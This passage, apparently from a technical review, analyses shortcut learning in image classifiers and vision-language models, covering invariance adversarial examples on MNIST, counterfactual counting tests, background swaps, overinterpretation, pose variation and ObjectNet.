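To expose a classifier that labels every green landscape "cow", a tester has to replace the cow with a horse and leave the grass alone. Researchers have made two kinds of images that change the object but keep the surrounding cues. Some turn one class into another, such as a handwritten 3 edited into a 5. Others change one detail of a familiar thing, such as a dog given a fifth leg, and the researchers then ask a vision-language model about that detail. In both cases the model often gives the answer that was right for the original picture. These failures are evidence of different things, because the edited 3 now belongs to another class while the five-legged dog is still a dog.

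### Invariance adversarial examples

An *invariance adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered so that its reference label changes but the model's answer does not. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to an image *x*, and *O*(*x*) for the reference label. Tramèr and colleagues start from an image that the model labels correctly and set three conditions for the altered image *x*′:

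- The model's answer stays the same: *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).
- The reference label changes to another class: *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*), and people can still label *x*′.
- The change is small: ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

For a perturbation adversarial example, the model's answer changes and the reference label stays the same.

The requirement that people can still label the image excludes a scribbled-over 3 and a pasture with the cow removed. The limit on the size of the change prevents testers from counting every ordinary mistake as an attack. Without it, a tester could replace a 3 with any 8 that the model misreads as a 3.

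Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced the idea, set no limit on the size of the change. They look for images with different reference labels that produce exactly the same values in some layer of the network or in its final label scores. This is much stricter than requiring the same predicted label, since a network can label two images "cow" with very different scores.

### Information that a network ignores

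Every classifier has to ignore some differences, such as where in the picture a cow stands. Jacobsen and colleagues call a network *excessively invariant* if it also ignores differences that determine the class.

An artificial task shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Each input is a point in 100-dimensional space on a sphere of radius 1 or 10, and the classifier has to identify which sphere it is on. The squares of the point's 100 coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 100 on the outer one. Suppose a classifier adds up only 40 of the squares. For a typical point, the sum is about 0.4 on the inner sphere and 40 on the outer one, so a threshold of 10 separates the two almost perfectly. But if those 40 coordinates are all zero for a point on the outer sphere, the sum is 0 and the classifier labels the point "inner".

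Random test points almost never look like that, so held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the fault. Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained networks reached almost perfect accuracy while ignoring up to 60% of the coordinates. Their own network scored 100%, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

#### One image's content with another's scores

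Nobody can write down which information in a photograph matters, and an ordinary network discards information at many steps, so finding out what it ignored is hard. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network in which every step is reversible. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that would be 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses 1,000 of them as scores for the labels and ignores the rest. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, about as many as VGG-19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

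They then joined the 1,000 scores from one photograph to the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new image. The new image looked like the photograph that supplied the ignored numbers, but by construction the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the photograph that supplied the scores. A ResNet-152 can't run backwards, so they adjusted the pixels step by step until the scores nearly matched, and got the same result.

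The experiment shows that the scores hardly constrain what a picture looks like, but it doesn't show that the network ignores objects in ordinary photographs. An image that takes its scores from a teapot and the rest from an ox is an invariance error only when compared with the teapot, and is an ordinary perturbation error when compared with the ox. The network would probably still answer "ox" if given an unaltered photograph of an ox.

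A result with handwritten digits is better evidence. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the numbers that the original classifier did not use, and it identified the digits even better than the original did. So the network had kept much information about the digit that it did not use in its answer.

#### A different loss

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence and never for using all of it. Their alternative uses the second classifier as an opponent:

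loss = −ln *p* + ln *q*

Here *p* is still the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and *q* is the probability the second classifier assigns to that label based on the ignored numbers. The second classifier learns to raise *q*, while the network learns to raise *p* and lower *q*. If training succeeds, the second classifier can do no better than guess.

The reasoning behind this uses *mutual information*, written *I*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Because the network is reversible, its output contains everything the image reveals about the label, and this total splits into two parts:

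*I*(label; image) = *I*(label; ignored numbers) + *I*(label; scores, given the ignored numbers)

If the ignored numbers contain no information about the label, all of that information must be in the scores. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that this remains true for altered images, provided that the alteration adds no information about the label to the ignored numbers and that the scores can be interpreted without them.

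To test the new loss, they added an extra cue to MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge indicated the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel, or with the textures shuffled. All the networks made almost no errors while the cue was present. The table gives their error rates without it.

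| Network | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, standard loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points, but their baseline is a ResNet, which also differs in design. For the same reversible network, the gains are 22 and 14 points. The new loss clearly helps, but the network still misreads 35% of digits because one pixel is missing, so it still relies heavily on that pixel.

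### Turning a 3 into a 5

The hybrid photographs change everything a person can see, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest change that gives an image a new class. They used MNIST digits because MNIST was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks to resist fairly large perturbations. In their best-known example, changing 20 of the image's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a network trained to resist perturbations still classifies it as a 3.

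Their software takes a digit and searches the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then copies the pixels that differ into the original digit, or only some groups of them if that is enough. The software makes these edits without a classifier, so the same altered digits can test any network. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits mixed with unaltered ones, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

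When the number of changed pixels was limited, 55% of the edits succeeded. A typical successful edit changed about 26 pixels. The other edits could change every pixel, but only by a limited amount on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At a limit of 0.3, 21% of the automated edits and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. Raising the limit to 0.4 increased these rates to 37% and 88%.

The jump at 0.4 makes sense because nearly every MNIST pixel is either black or white. Within that limit, an editor can darken an old white stroke to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4 where a new stroke should go, leaving a difference of only 0.2. At a limit of 0.5, the editor could turn every digit into the same plain grey.

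The next table shows how often four networks agreed with people about the successful automated edits. The limits in the first column were used in training, and Binary-ABS is a different kind of defence.

| Network | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
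| Adversarially trained, ℓ₂ limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All the defended networks did worse than the undefended one in every column, though the samples are small. The column for 0.3 covers just 21 edited images, and the undefended network classified only seven of them (33%) correctly.

#### A correct proof and a wrong answer

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter the network's correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested this network on their edits with the same limit. The network agreed with people on 63% of the automated edits (60% in the paper's introduction) and 12% of the handmade ones.

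The proof is correct. It guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, and the network did give the original label for 96% of the automated edits. But people changed their label for 37% of those edits, so a network that never changes its answer will agree with people on the remaining 63%. In the same way, the 12% is what remains after 88% of the handmade edits succeeded. These figures therefore mainly measure how many of the permitted edits change the digit. Tramèr and colleagues say that the attack can reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is right about the number, but the network reliably gives the old digit rather than guessing.

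### Distances that don't match human judgement

The certified network fails because its builders treated every change of up to 0.4 as harmless. A smaller limit would avoid this failure, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no limit solves the problem.

Suppose that moving a 3 sideways by one pixel changes 60 pixels, while changing 20 pixels turns it into a 5. Measured by the number of changed pixels, the 5 is closer to the original than the shifted 3 is. Training a network to keep its answer for changes of up to 15 pixels does not prevent it from misreading the shifted 3. Any limit high enough to cover the shift would also require the network to label the 5 as a "3".

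They call a measure of distance *aligned* with human judgement if any two images of the same class are always closer together than any two images of different classes that share one of them. In symbols, whenever *x* and *x*₁ have the same reference label and *x*₂ has a different one,

dist(*x*, *x*₁) < dist(*x*, *x*₂)

Such a measure would remove the trade-off, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building it is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The idea of the proof is simple. Given an aligned distance and one labelled picture of each class, anyone could label a new image by finding the closest of those pictures, and the answer would always be right. (The reverse is also true, because a perfect classifier supplies an aligned distance immediately: 0 if two images have the same label and 1 if they don't.)

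A limit on perturbation size that is too high forces the network to make invariance errors. One that is too low allows sensitivity errors, but the network might avoid them for some other reason. Training against perturbations of a fixed size therefore can't prevent both kinds of error, but it doesn't follow that every network must make one of them, since people read both the shifted 3 and the 5 correctly.

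Networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 per pixel also did worse on the invariance examples than an undefended network. The argument doesn't predict this, because changes that small can't turn one digit into another. Adversarial training apparently makes networks ignore more than the changes they were trained against.

Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues that seems to conflict with this. Engstrom and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks, it is hard to find two images of different classes with nearly the same final scores, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues found such pairs easily in ordinary networks. The results are compatible, because an adversarially trained network's scores may depend on much more of what is visible in an image while its top-scoring label still stays the same under small changes that matter.

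#### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues use a model to explain why an over-defended network can still do well on ordinary test digits. In the model, the true class is the sign of one measurement, *x*₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second measurement, *x*₂, is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in the real world, but in the cleaned-up data set it nearly always has the same sign as *x*₁.

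Suppose an adversary can change each measurement by up to 0.99. This can't reverse the sign of *x*₂, which corresponds to the pasture in the cow example, so a classifier that uses only *x*₂ gives the same answers and gets a nearly perfect robustness score. But changing *x*₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses its sign and therefore the true class, while the classifier's answer stays the same.

MNIST seems to contain such features. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly good evidence. It is also robust to the attack, since a white pixel darkened by 0.4 is still at 0.6.

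The model suggests that varying the irrelevant measurement during training could help. When Tramèr and colleagues shifted and rotated the training digits and also perturbed them, the networks agreed with people more often about the invariance examples. But those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, added invariance examples to the training set. They made 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' software, had ten people label them, and tested a small convolutional network on 100 handmade examples.

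| Training | Ordinary digits | Perturbation examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| With perturbation examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

When networks trained on perturbation and invariance examples together, neither score matched the best result for that kind of example. Training on one kind and then the other worked less well. After a network had learned from perturbation examples, further training on invariance examples cut its accuracy on perturbation examples from 88.9% to 52.1%. The labels also had to come from people, because training with labels assigned by the software reduced the standard network's accuracy on ordinary digits to 7.9%. This makes the method laborious, and 500 labelled digits are far easier to collect than an equivalent set for 1,000 kinds of object.

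### Natural photographs

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off for photographs. In one example, an edit with an ℓ₂ size of 19 replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. They describe random noise of the same size as imperceptible. A network that must keep its answer for every change of size 19 will therefore label the pineapple "goldfinch". The same will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

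But 19 is a large limit. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, would alter each colour value by about 0.05. That is more than five times what the ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 allowed in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10. The example proves that the distance is misaligned with human judgement, but it doesn't prove that the networks people train have this problem.

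Tramèr and colleagues also cite examples that limit how much each colour value can change. A change of 16 steps out of 255 can make a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet label. With 25 steps, edits to CIFAR-10 photographs have reliably misled people, and with 32 steps they can gradually turn one class into another. Some defences aimed to resist changes of 32 steps, so they may have been trained to ignore the object. These limits are two to four times as large as the 3% of the colour range in Wang and colleagues' attacks, and we can't tell from these examples how often a 3% change can alter what a photograph shows.

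### Familiar things with one detail altered

Researchers testing vision-language models can avoid the question of distance by altering one clearly visible detail of a familiar thing and asking the model about that detail. The altered picture is called a *counterfactual image*.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested whether models count what is in a picture or repeat what is usually true. They had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and add a leg to each. After checking the results by hand, they kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern of the others. The set has 1,392 images, including three sizes of each picture.

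They tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five identified the subjects and counted correctly every time. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers described the familiar version of the subject, such as four legs for a dog shown with five.

| Subject | Alteration | Average accuracy |
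|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Logos | Extra or changed stripes, circles and so on | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% |

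The 17% average overstates the models' performance because it includes the illusions. These come with a yes-or-no question that random guessing would answer correctly half the time, and half of them are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

Some of the errors came from regularities within the picture itself rather than from knowledge about the world. The patterned grids were new, so no model could have memorised them, yet 43% of the answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

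Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?". The models were right about every original and about 25% of the altered versions. This adds less than it seems to, because the correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered pictures. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures.

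#### Removing the background

Accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38.14%, when Vo and colleagues removed the background. They infer that the background leads the models to the familiar answer. But in a related experiment with animals, they removed the "background" by cropping the picture to its lower half, which also removed most of the animal. The models may have improved because they could no longer tell what kind of animal it was.

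The share of familiar answers fell by about 41 points, from 75.7% to 35.1%, nearly twice the gain in accuracy. Answers that were neither correct nor familiar rose from about 7% to 27%. So when the models stopped giving the familiar number, they were right only about half the time, which means they had trouble counting as well as a bias towards the usual count. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on the full images, which also suggests that counting skill is part of the problem.

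### Counting in newer models

Those five models are now old, and a more careful test has since appeared. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary image and a copy in which one part appears an unusual number of times, such as a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels or a cat with three legs. They kept most of the counts small so that counting would be easy, and checked every pair by hand.

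The test covered 16 models, 14 of which anyone can download. The other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each question had four possible answers, including the true count and the usual count.

| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The two best downloadable models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered images. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, so a high score on those is weak evidence that a model is counting.

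When the models answered incorrectly about altered images, they gave the usual count 77% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. When they had to write the number themselves, their average accuracy was similar, at 46.8%.

The human figures are somewhat inflated. Each is a majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes, while each model answered alone. Participants also had to pass a short qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew what to expect. But that warning can't explain a gap of 48 points, because warning the models helped them little.

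Accuracy on altered images also varied widely by subject: it was 82% for buildings and 20% for insects and similar creatures. It was 69% when the true count was two and 20% when it was seven or more. The size of the counts may also explain why the models got 78% of the altered flags right here, compared with 9% in Vo and colleagues' test, since two red circles on a Japanese flag are easier to count than fourteen stripes.

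#### Blurring, warnings and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that the models recognise the animal and then recall the usual number instead of counting. Replacing "parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must be identifying the animal from the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways to make the models count.

| Intervention | Models tested | Gain in accuracy | Fall in usual answers |
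|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Increase attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Each of these closes roughly a tenth of the gap between ordinary and altered images. The blurring makes the animal harder to recognise but also shows the model where to look, and either effect could explain the gain.

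Alzahrani and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, people's fast, automatic thinking. If that were the whole explanation, slow reasoning should have helped much more than it did. However, they tested reasoning on only four downloadable models, with one run each, and switched it off for all 16 models in the main experiment. Sonnet 5 therefore scored 47.5% without reasoning, and may score much higher with it.

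Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, up to about 40% on some of their questions, and then declined. They attribute the decline to overthinking. But models may also reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them, in which case the longer reasoning would not be causing the decline. When o4-mini had tools to crop and enlarge images, its accuracy kept rising with time, but it used the tools for only 30% of the questions.

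#### Evidence that the count is available inside

The fourth intervention in the table, artificially increasing attention to the parts to be counted, helps show whether the models detect the extra parts at all. Without the intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to these parts was 35% higher when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and Gemma-3-4B's was 20% higher. Increasing this attention raised accuracy without giving the models new information. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have part of the necessary evidence but underuse it. They acknowledge that the gain of 3.3 points is an upper bound, because they tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best.

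Vo and colleagues tested whether a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, represents the number of legs on an animal. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the output of the model's image network, and it was right 95% of the time. A similar classifier that used the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time. The complete model scored 50% because it answered "four" almost every time.

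This looks like strong evidence that the image network registers the fifth leg and the language model overrides it, but the five-legged animals came from a second round of editing. If the four-legged ones did not go through that round, the classifier could have learned to detect traces of the editing, which is the kind of shortcut these tests are supposed to find. A control with plain drawings of four or five rectangles avoids this problem, and the classifier reached 99% on it. The complete model got only 66% right, even though nobody expects a picture to contain a particular number of rectangles, so it is also bad at counting.

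Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, found a similar pattern without altering any pictures. In one example, models had to complete a sentence about women playing a game on a beach, given a photograph in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball, and some filled in "volleyball". When Gemma 3 4B made this kind of mistake, it still confirmed 93% of the time that the right activity or object was in the picture, and 88% of the time that it belonged to the right people. But it rejected the false alternative, such as women playing volleyball, only 16% of the time. The correct answer was again "yes" to the questions it got right and "no" to the one it got wrong, so a general tendency to say "yes" probably explains part of the pattern. It doesn't explain all of it, because the same model rejected the false alternative 60% of the time when it had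 completed the sentence correctly.

Fang and colleagues also object to counterfactual images in general, because studies that use them rely on an unverified assumption that a model trained on ordinary data can handle such images at all. This objection has some force for five-headed giraffes, but less for buildings with extra chimneys, because such buildings exist and the models mostly counted their chimneys correctly.

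### The five-legged dog

Whether a dog with five legs is an invariance adversarial example depends on the list of labels. If the labels are animals, such as "dog" and "cat", the reference label is still "dog", and a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. If the labels are numbers of legs, the reference label changes from "four" to "five", and a model that still answers "four" has made an invariance error.

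The counting tests therefore examine what a model reports about the parts of one particular animal. A model could fail all of them and still tell dogs from wolves perfectly, or count every leg correctly and be unable to tell a dog from a table.

When a model makes the typical error of answering that a five-legged dog has four legs, this is evidence that it *has* recognised the dog, because otherwise it would have no usual number to give. The familiar answers became much rarer when Vo and colleagues hid most of the picture, which fits this explanation. The digit is different because only the arrangement of its strokes makes an image a 5, so a network that still answers "3" is not using what distinguishes the two classes.

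In some of the counterfactual images, the count is part of what defines the object, as with the digit. A board with nine columns is not a chessboard, and a flag with two red circles is not the flag of Japan. An average over dogs, flags and boards therefore mixes errors about a detail with errors about the class.

Answering "four" for a dog with three visible legs also has a sensible basis, since in an ordinary photograph the fourth leg is usually behind the others. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of images with a part removed but only 22 to 36% of those with a part added, as expected if the models treat missing parts as hidden. The answer is still wrong, because the pictures clearly show that the leg is missing, and people got nearly all of them right. Inferring that an animal has four legs because it is a dog is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues'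 sense.

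## Backgrounds, viewpoints and new test sets

Cows on beaches are rare but real, so a classifier that mislabels them will make mistakes in ordinary use. Researchers have tested classifiers on intact objects in unusual surroundings, at unusual angles, and in photographs that another classifier got wrong. Accuracy usually drops a lot. The reason is harder to find, because a new photograph generally differs from the training photographs in several ways at once.

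### Sufficient and necessary cues

A cue is *sufficient* for a model if the model answers correctly from that cue alone, and *necessary* if the model fails without it. Cue sensitivity, as defined earlier, measures sufficiency, and reliance measures necessity.

Suppose a classifier labels an image "camel" whenever it detects a hump or sand. Sand is then sufficient for the label but not necessary, because the classifier applies it to an empty desert and also to a camel on a lawn. Someone who tested only one of these images would conclude that the classifier relies on the landscape if the image was the desert, or on the animal if it was the camel on a lawn. If a different classifier required both a hump and sand, sand would be necessary but not sufficient.

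Replacing a background is also different from removing it. Suppose a third classifier adds up points, with a hump counting 2 towards "camel", sand 1 towards "camel", and grass 3 towards "cow". It labels a camel correctly on a plain grey background, so it doesn't need the sand. On a lawn it answers "cow", by 3 points to 2. This error shows that grass can mislead the classifier, but a tester could easily mistake it for evidence that the classifier needs sand.

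### Replacing the surroundings

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran both kinds of test on the same photographs. They grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, with 450 test photographs in each. They cut out the objects with an image-editing algorithm and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They made the background-only pictures by covering the object with a repeated strip of its surroundings.

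The table compares two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the nine classes. Guessing would get 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

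The second row is a control. Cutting out an object leaves ragged edges and sometimes removes part of it, which could cause errors on any background. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the background's influence by the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6 points for the first network and 14 for the second. The first network lost another 14 points from the cutting and pasting itself, so without the control, a tester would have blamed the background for the full 20-point drop.

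The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but the one trained on nine classes is much better at guessing from the background and depends on it more. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's larger number of categories nor its larger number of photographs explained much of this difference, and they leave the question open.

They also trained networks only on backgrounds, and these networks labelled 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly. This shows how much information the backgrounds contain, but an ordinary network may not have learned to use all of it. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did only slightly better than guessing when given only the background.

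Two other figures from this work are worst cases, so they are less alarming than they sound. Xiao and colleagues report that for 87.5% of objects, at least one of the many backgrounds they tried from other classes made the network answer with the background's class. If each background had an independent 0.2% chance of misleading the network, a tester who tried 1,000 of them would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one that worked. But some backgrounds misled the network far more often than 0.2% of the time. The most misleading insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for about half of the objects that were not insects.

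They also conclude that networks *require* the background for about 35% of the photographs. They counted a photograph if the network labelled the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. As with the camel on the lawn, the new background may have misled the network, or the cutting may have damaged the object. The figure also comes from a network trained on a smaller set of about 45,000 photographs. For the two ResNet-50s in the table, the share can't be above 25%, because they labelled about 76% of the objects on random backgrounds correctly.

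More accurate networks were generally better at guessing from the background alone, but they also depended on it less. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the least accurate got 15.7% of the background-only pictures right, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points when the background became uninformative. The most accurate got 20.6% right, and its accuracy fell by 7.8 points.

A plain background avoids misleading the network with another class's surroundings, but it may itself be unfamiliar. Bersch and colleagues place cut-out objects on black, on white, and on random noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as natural images. If a network fails on black but succeeds on noise, the black background probably caused the failure.

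#### Camera traps

Pasted pictures are artificial, so photographs whose backgrounds vary naturally are useful. Biologists set up cameras in the wild to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 such pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal, including bobcats and coyotes. They trained an Inception-v3 network on pictures from ten of the sites. Its error rate was 19% on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and 41% on pictures from nine new sites.

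The mixture of animals differed from site to site, so a network could use the background as a shortcut, much as in the pneumonia example. If most pictures from one camera show coyotes, a network can often label them correctly from the rocks behind the animal, but this doesn't work at a new site with a different background.

The sites differed in camera type, lighting and angle as well as background. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash. The extra 22 points of error are a realistic estimate of how much worse a trained network does when installed at a new site, but only an upper limit on the effect of the background.

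### A few pixels that are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) give the most extreme evidence that a cue alone can be enough for a network to label an image. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they deleted 95% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs, and networks still labelled the photographs correctly from the remaining 5%.

For each photograph, the software hid each pixel in turn and found the one whose absence affected the network's output least. It hid that pixel permanently and repeated the search among the rest until only 5% remained, or about 51 of 1,024. The remaining pixels kept their original colours and positions. To a person, they look like scattered dots. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18.

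| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | Whole photographs | 95.2% |
| Whole photographs | The chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Whole photographs | A random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| The chosen 5% | The chosen 5% | 95.0% |
| A random 5% | A random 5% | 51.3% |

The ResNet-18 was on average slightly more confident about the dots than about the whole photographs. Four people who tried to label the dots for 100 photographs got 19% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call this failing *overinterpretation*, meaning that a network confidently assigns a class based on pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise.

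The chosen pixels were enough for the network to label the photograph, but it may not normally depend on them. Many different sets of 51 pixels might work for the same photograph, and the search returns whichever one it happens to find. When Carter and colleagues tested one ResNet-18's pixel sets on another that differed only in its random starting weights, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. Most of the sets therefore work only for the network they came from, as one would expect if the search partly exploits quirks in that network's weights.

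Carter and colleagues conclude instead that the dots are real statistical patterns in CIFAR-10, and that a network can score well by learning them rather than the objects. A new network trained on the dots reached 95% accuracy on the dots from test photographs, even if its design differed from that of the network used in the search.

This argument may be flawed. The software selected pixels to preserve the first network's answer, which was usually right, so the positions of the surviving pixels may encode the label even if the same pixels would not be especially helpful in an ordinary photograph. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with wrong labels by testing the second network on unaltered photographs. The networks trained on dots were tested on more dots, selected in the same way.

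The results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception-v3 trained on a chosen 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with about 77% for a normal one. The remaining pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs they clustered near the edges.

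Carter and colleagues interpret the clustering as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But they also found that the search method affects where the selected pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, their faster method, which they also used for ImageNet, favoured the edges, while the slower one gave a different pattern. For one network, they traced a cluster along the bottom edge to how the software broke ties. The sky was enough for the network to classify the image as "traffic light", but the lamps and casing might have been enough too.

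### Moving the object

Photographs also tend to show objects from a few familiar angles. Fire engines, for example, usually appear upright and from the front or side. A network could learn to recognize those views without learning anything that would help it recognize a fire engine lying on its roof.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3 on detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. The network correctly labelled 83% of pictures showing each object from 36 ordinary views, slightly better than its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs. When the researchers placed the objects at random distances, positions and rotations, it correctly labelled only 3.09% of the pictures of the median object.

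Alcorn and colleagues could typically cause an error by turning an object only about 8 to 10 degrees from a view that the network had labelled correctly. The wrong answers were also very diverse. Across the 30 objects, the network used 990 of its 1,000 labels.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pictures people could label. Many show the object far away, and the network's correct answers were mostly for nearby objects. Others show a vehicle from directly below or so close that only part of it is visible. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an object in an arbitrary pose "ill-posed". But some of the errors are on pictures that anyone could label, such as an overturned school bus. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs with similar poses that the network got wrong.

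"Strike (with) a Pose" reports that 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet. This is weak evidence that the two networks share a weakness, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses anyway. Better evidence of a shared weakness is that ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 28% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

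Adding the missing poses to the training set greatly reduced errors only on the objects in that set. After training on random views of the 30 models, AlexNet's error rate on those models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other models from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned what one particular fire engine looks like from every side, but not much about other fire engines. However, the training set had only one model per category, so the network had little chance to learn what fire engines have in common.

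#### Household objects in odd places

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) varied the surroundings and pose together in real photographs. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each person an object, then randomly chose one of four rooms to put it in, how to turn it and one of three camera angles, so that none of these would indicate what the object was.

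The test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. On these 113, networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet's own photographs. The gap was this large both for networks from 2012 and for much better ones from 2018, which were more accurate on both sets.

The controls were imperfect because people could match the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are easier to prop up than others. The set also contains only objects that a person can carry around a house, and some, such as safety pins, usually appear in someone's hand.

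### Cropping to the object

In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) argues that comparing results on ImageNet and ObjectNet mixes two tasks. Most ImageNet photographs show one object, often close up. ObjectNet photographs show a room with several objects, so a classifier that answers "table" for a banana on a table may have correctly named something in the picture. Borji drew a box around the intended object in all 18,574 photographs from the 113 shared categories and tested six networks on what was inside the boxes.

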